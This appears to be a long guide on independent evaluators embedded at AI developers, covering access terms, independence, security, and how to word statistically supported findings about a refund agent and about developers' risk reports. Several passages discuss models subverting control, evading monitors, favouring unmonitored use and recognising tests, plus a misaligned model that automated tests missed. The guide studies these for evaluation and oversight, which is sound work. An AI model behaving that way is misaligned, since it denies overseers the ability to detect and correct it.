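- **Transparency.** Evaluators can speak freely to the company's board and publish their evidence. The company can ask only for narrow redactions, within a time limit.
- **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators keep their funding and do not face lawsuits for reaching unwelcome conclusions by reasonable methods.
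- **Access.** Evaluators can use the same systems, data and tools as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and can speak to staff one to one.

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closest to meeting the condition on access. OpenAI's agreements are more varied, with four organisations studying different questions. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing, equipment and workspace, but its access and right to publish fall short of the letter's conditions.

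### Turning access into evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states a common doubt in its title. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, ran into this problem when they investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI in July and August. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, far too much to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They also could not query the model involved or inspect the infrastructure data directly.

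Even with good access, evaluators can be unsure what their evidence shows. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's first report had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained quite uncertain about what it meant.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators start from the developer's safety claims and try to verify or disprove them. OpenAI has adopted a similar approach. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), OpenAI defines a safety claim as a specific assertion that can be tested with evidence, with its conditions, assumptions and limits stated.

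One claim Apollo will check is that training did not give OpenAI's models an incentive to subvert control. Some of the evidence could come from training environments, which are practice tasks together with the rules for rewarding the model. A single environment that rewards a model for disabling its monitor would disprove the claim. If an evaluator examines 299 randomly chosen environments and finds no such flaw, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the environments have one. If there are 50,000 environments, almost 500 could still be flawed. The calculation also assumes that the sample is random, which an embedded evaluator can ensure by drawing it personally.

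Another claim is that no model has attempted subversion during internal use. One clear attempt in the logs would disprove it. Finding none supports the claim only if the monitors would have detected an attempt, so Apollo will also examine whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

Results are more convincing if another team can reproduce them. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeating a test is difficult when the model, logs and tools exist only inside one company. At a minimum, the developer should keep the tested version of the model and the data so that a second team can repeat the analysis under the same security rules.

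### Independence and authority

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small and too weak to be a real check on it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have a conflict of interest.

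Few people have the skills for this work, and many of them know each other. Charnock, Williams and colleagues therefore consider it impractical to exclude everyone with connections to a developer. They prefer disclosure, staff rotation and a waiting period before an evaluator joins the company or one of its rivals. They also suggest that colleagues who do not work inside the developer review the findings. Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no shares in the company they assess and do not depend on it financially or operationally.

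These rules still leave the evaluators' authority dependent on the developer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors. SE Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. An evaluator who wants to keep the access may choose not to dispute a doubtful redaction, even if nobody applies pressure. A law could give evaluators a right to stay. Until then, publishing the terms at least lets outsiders notice if a developer withdraws them.

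### Security and cost

A remote evaluator with deep access needs credentials that work over the internet. Anyone who stole them might be able to copy the weights, remove safety controls or insert a hidden behaviour. On-site work reduces this risk, because the evaluator uses company laptops in a supervised room and the developer can check anything that leaves. The European Central Bank's inspectors work similarly, with lockable offices and read-only access to the inspected bank's systems.

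Embedded evaluators can also overhear conversations about unrelated projects. A waiting period before they can join a competitor makes them less likely to pass on what they heard. Charnock, Williams and colleagues point out that an evaluator under a strict waiting period may in some respects be a smaller risk than an employee, who may be free to move straight to a rival.

The developer also faces a legal risk. A court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could likewise order the disclosure of an embedded evaluator's notes. A developer that expects this may share less in writing, which would make the assessment worse.

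Assessments can take a lot of money and time. The analysis of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 of AI services, and two planned days at OpenAI became six. Evaluators who spend months at one company also cannot test models elsewhere meanwhile. Charnock, Williams and colleagues expect the benefits to be much larger than the costs, though they quantify neither. Preventing one incident like the Hugging Face break-in could save enough to pay for many assessments, since OpenAI reported that the break-in had caused great cost and delays to its research.

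### Which gaps remain

Embedded outsiders can learn things about a model's training history that they could not learn from the finished model. During one phase of o3's training, the share of its reasoning that mentioned being in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. An evaluator with checkpoints and training records can see when this happened and look for the cause. Anthropic reviews its training environments for incentives to seek power, but it has not measured how well the review works, and some problematic environments got through. An embedded team could plant a few flawed environments and count how many the review catches.

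The agreements so far cover only part of this history. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers a single reinforcement-learning run, so it could miss a problem that began in earlier training. Evaluators can also inspect internal use, which was impossible from outside, but Charnock, Williams and colleagues warn that findings about monitoring go out of date quickly because developers keep changing their systems. Employees may also move sensitive discussions to places the evaluators cannot see.

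An embedded evaluator still needs tests that can detect misalignment. Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in a model nicknamed Hacker-Opus, even though it was very willing to join a simulation of the Hugging Face attack. An outsider who reran the same tests with full access would also have missed it.

An assessment at the developer also cannot replace one at the company using the model. The retailer still needs its own audit to support the refund claim, because evaluators at OpenAI will not see its system prompt, its refund tool or its mix of honest and dishonest customers.

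Finally, embedding affects only the companies that agree to it. Charnock, Williams and colleagues worry that a voluntary system exposes well-intentioned developers to embarrassment and lawsuits while shielding those that refuse. Illinois will require audits of large developers, but that requirement alone does not guarantee auditors the kind of access that METR has at Anthropic.

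## Writing a finding that the evidence supports

Most readers of an assessor's finding will never see a test transcript, so they rely on the assessor to say what the tests showed and how much can be concluded from them.

### What goes into a finding

There is no single format yet for reporting evaluation results. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on a Canadian government site, notes that developers, outside evaluators, agencies and independent researchers disclose different things. It proposes common principles so that readers can interpret and compare results. The AI Evaluator Forum wants embedded evaluators to disclose their methods, what kind of access they had and the terms of the evaluation along with the results.

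Suppose the assessor has run 30,000 conversations with the refund agent and found no unauthorised refund. A complete finding could look like this:

| What to state | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| System tested | The configuration that the retailer committed to on 1 December 2026: weights, system prompt, tools, filters and sampling settings |
| Access | Black-box access to the whole agent, with a test copy of the payment system, the order records and the chat logs; no weights or training internals |
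| Claim | With 95% confidence, the agent pays an unauthorised refund in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations |
| Test distribution | A random sample of chats from September to November, one per customer, which simulated customers re-enacted; 1% of them wanted money they were not owed |
| Trials and failures | 30,000 independent conversations, no failures, no trials left out |
| Bound | 0.9985 in 10,000 |
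| Grader error | A program compared every payment with the order records; it caught all 200 unauthorised payments that the assessor planted |
| Not tested | Photos, repeated attempts by one customer, errors in the order records, promises of a refund without a payment |
| When it lapses | When the configuration or the refund policy changes, when dishonest customers exceed 1% of the total, or on 1 June 2027 |

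The retailer's managers may read only one sentence, so it should include the main limits of the finding. It could read, "The agent made no unauthorised refunds in 30,000 test conversations like those of this autumn, which supports a rate below about 1 in 10,000, at 95% confidence, for conversations of that kind."

The bound is so close to the limit that even a small allowance for failures the grading program misses pushes it over. Catching 200 out of 200 planted payments supports a detection rate of at least 98.2%, at 97.5% confidence. At the same confidence, the 30,000 conversations support a rate of detectable failures below 1.23 in 10,000. Dividing that rate by the detection rate gives an upper bound of 1.25 in 10,000, or 1 in 8,000, for all failures. Each of the two bounds has a 2.5% error allowance, so the combined result has an allowance of at most 5%. The assessor can report 1 in 10,000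 and state the assumption that the program misses nothing, or report 1 in 8,000 without it. Supporting 1 in 10,000 without the assumption would take about 37,600 conversations. Even then, the planted payments test the program only on the kinds of error that the assessor thought of.

### Four overstatements

The same result is easy to exaggerate, sometimes by changing only a few words:

- "The agent does not make unauthorised refunds." The assessor saw none in 30,000 conversations, but the agent could still make one in the next.
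- "There is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1 in 10,000." That depends on how common bad agents are. Suppose 1,000 agents take the test, of which ten never fail and 990 fail exactly once in 10,000 conversations. All ten good agents pass, but so do about 49 of the others, so more than 80% of the agents that pass do not meet the claim. The correct statement is that an agent with a rate of 1 in 10,000 or higher would pass at most 5% of the time.
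- "Dishonest customers cannot trick the agent." Only about 300 of the conversations involved dishonest customers, which supports a failure rate below 1% for them. If they became a tenth of the traffic, the overall rate could be 1 in 1,000 without contradicting the test.
- "This model is safe for handling refunds." The assessor tested one shop's prompt, tools and customers. Another shop with the same model and a more generous payment tool would need its own test.

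### Combining different kinds of evidence

Suppose the assessor has two more results. One is a proof, based on the payment tool's code, that the tool rejects every refund command without a matching order. The other is a directed search of 10,000 conversations that found no way to get an unauthorised refund.

Neither the proof nor the search lowers the bound. The remaining failures could all be of a kind the proof doesn't cover, such as a refund for a parcel that did arrive. The proof adds a guarantee that doesn't depend on the mix of customers. If requests about invented orders become ten times as common, the tool will still reject all of them. The search gives no failure rate but provides some evidence about attackers who try harder than the customers in the sample. The assessor should therefore report the three results side by side, each with its own scope, and state how many planted weaknesses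 the same search found.

An assessor who wants a single overall judgement can multiply the chances that each piece of evidence is misleading only if the pieces could not be wrong for the same reason. For example, the assessor might think there is a 5% chance that the trials are misleading, a 10% chance that the proof is, and a 20% chance that the search is. These are personal judgements, unrelated to the 95% confidence level. If the condition holds, multiplying them gives a 0.1% chance that all three are misleading at once.

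Here they could. If the order database lists delivered parcels as lost, the payment tool finds a valid order and pays. The grading program uses the same database, so it sees nothing wrong in either the trials or the search. If there is a 2% chance of such an error, the chance that all three are misleading is at least 2%, or 20 times the product. Without knowing how the errors are related, the assessor can state only these limits:

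$$P(\text{all three misleading})\le 0.05 \qquad P(\text{at least one misleading})\le 0.05+0.10+0.20=0.35$$

The first limit, the smallest of the three probabilities, applies when any one sound result would be enough for the conclusion. The second applies when the conclusion needs all three results to be sound.

The same problem arises in arguments about catastrophic risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely" in its models. It gives four supporting claims that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training processes of the models in question, and the alignment assessment. Combining these claims strengthens the argument less if they share a source of error. For example, if Anthropic's models had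 been recognising tests for several generations, both the experience with earlier models and the new assessment would look too good. One limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may be more aware of being evaluated than it believes.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

An assessor can agree with a conclusion without accepting the argument for it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section of the August report for METR. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out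 of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, which limits how much a reassuring result should raise a reader's confidence. Suppose a reader starts out 80% sure that the risk is low. If the methods would indicate low risk 95% of the time when the risk is low and 90% of the time when it is high, a reassuring result raises the reader's confidence to only 81%.

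The reason for agreeing also affects how long the agreement lasts. A finding that depends on a model's limited capabilities is out of date once the developer has a much more capable model, even if the safeguards and training methods stay the same.

Jurkovic and colleagues stated the conditions of their review at the top, so readers can allow for them. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions. METR changed some wording and improved some methodology after Anthropic's comments but kept its conclusions.

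An earlier review distinguished even more sharply between the conclusion and the evidence for it. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR objected to the small sample, coarse questions and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic used as part of its evidence, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field. The absence of reports is useful evidence only to the extent that such automation would have become public.

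Evaluators sometimes need to give two answers to one question. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A single verdict of "low risk" would have left out the second point, which matters more for what the developer should do next.

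### Starting from the developer's claims

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) applies the group's claim-based method to the risk that models subvert the methods used to align and control them or their successors. To continue developing frontier models safely, according to Apollo, a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
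2. Strong evaluations and red teaming suggest that the model has no propensity for it.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors would detect reasoning about it.

Each claim gives the assessor an idea of what evidence to look for. But the claims depend on one another, since nobody can support the third unless the monitoring works.

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, break that condition down into smaller claims. Among them are that monitors cover all internal use, that they would detect an agent operating outside the developer's control, and that the monitors themselves can be trusted. The last is a real question because the monitors are often built from the developer's own models. METR's discovery that changing one setting took an agent's traffic out of Anthropic's monitoring would be enough to disprove a claim of full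 coverage.

Suppose monitors cover 90% of internal use and detect 80% of the attempts there. If attempts are spread evenly across internal use, the monitors detect 72% of them, and the chance that they miss all of ten unrelated attempts is about 3 in a million. But if a model makes attempts only in unmonitored use, the monitors will miss all ten. The assessor can't use the 72% figure without evidence that the model doesn't favor unmonitored use for its attempts.

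In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, considers developers' claims too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra adds that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. Evaluators should therefore concentrate on producing evidence by forming their own hypotheses, looking for ways to test them, and publishing enough detail for outside scientists to reach their own conclusions, which would also let readers judge the evaluators.

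The August report gives this objection some support. Its argument about misalignment is laid out in eight numbered claims, but one of them is that catastrophic harm from a certain kind of misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated", and it is hard to think of an observation that would disprove that. The claim that monitors cover all internal use is much easier to test. When a developer's claims are that specific, an assessor can start from them. Otherwise, the assessor should ask for a more precise claim or investigate the question without one. If an assessor checks only the developer's claims, the developer decides which risks get attention.

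### When to refuse a conclusion

The assessor should give no verdict on a claim if the test would probably have produced the same result whether or not the claim was true, if nobody can establish which system was tested, or if the grader's error rate is higher than the rate being measured. Lack of time and signs of evaluation awareness can also be reasons to withhold a verdict, as in Apollo Research's three-day test of GPT-6 Astra.

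A narrower conclusion, such as a comparison between models, may still be possible. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists tests that compared GPT-5.6 Sol with recent OpenAI models and pre-release checkpoints on strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. A comparison doesn't require an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in real use, but it can still mislead if one model recognises the tests more often than the other.

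An assessor who declines to give a verdict on the claim should still report any failures, however short the test was. The finding should also state plainly that the system has not passed, because the developer may otherwise advertise that an independent expert examined it.

Evaluators are right to refuse, by default, to give a general verdict of "safe". The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has said the science is too new for independent evaluations to certify that a frontier system is safe. It values them as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities, and as a check on what companies say.

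### When to test again

Findings about AI systems go out of date quickly. Anthropic's August report covered its models as of 15 July, so it did not include Claude Opus 5, which came out later. AISI recommends retesting a released system after significant changes, such as a model update, a new tool, fine-tuning for a particular field or a longer context window. It also recommends retesting after outside developments, because a new agent framework or a new way round the safeguards can make an unchanged model more dangerous.

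For the refund agent, the work depends on what has changed:

| Change | What to redo |
|---|---|
| New weights, fine-tuning or lower numerical precision | All the conversations |
| A rewritten system prompt or filter | All the conversations, unless the change can affect only some of them |
| Photo uploads | Conversations with photos, and the rest too if the model or its general instructions changed |
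| A new refund policy | The grading rules, and all the conversations if the agent's instructions include the policy |
| More dishonest customers | A new sample with the new mix |
| A newly published trick | The directed search, and the trials too if customers start using the trick |
| New server hardware | A comparison of outputs with the tested version |

A partial retest can be enough if the assessor knows which conversations the change affects. Suppose the retailer adds instructions that load only when a customer mentions a gift card, which happens in 2% of conversations. The old result still applies to the other 98%, so they add at most about 1 failure per 10,000 conversations overall. The assessor then tests 600 gift-card conversations without a failure, which supports a failure rate below 0.5% for them. Because they make up only 2% of conversations, they add at most another 1 failure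 per 10,000 overall. The new bound is therefore 2 in 10,000, at 90% confidence because the two 5% error allowances add up. If the assessor tested 6,000 gift-card conversations without a failure, the bound would be 1.1 in 10,000. To get back below 1 in 10,000, the assessor would also have to test more conversations that don't mention gift cards.
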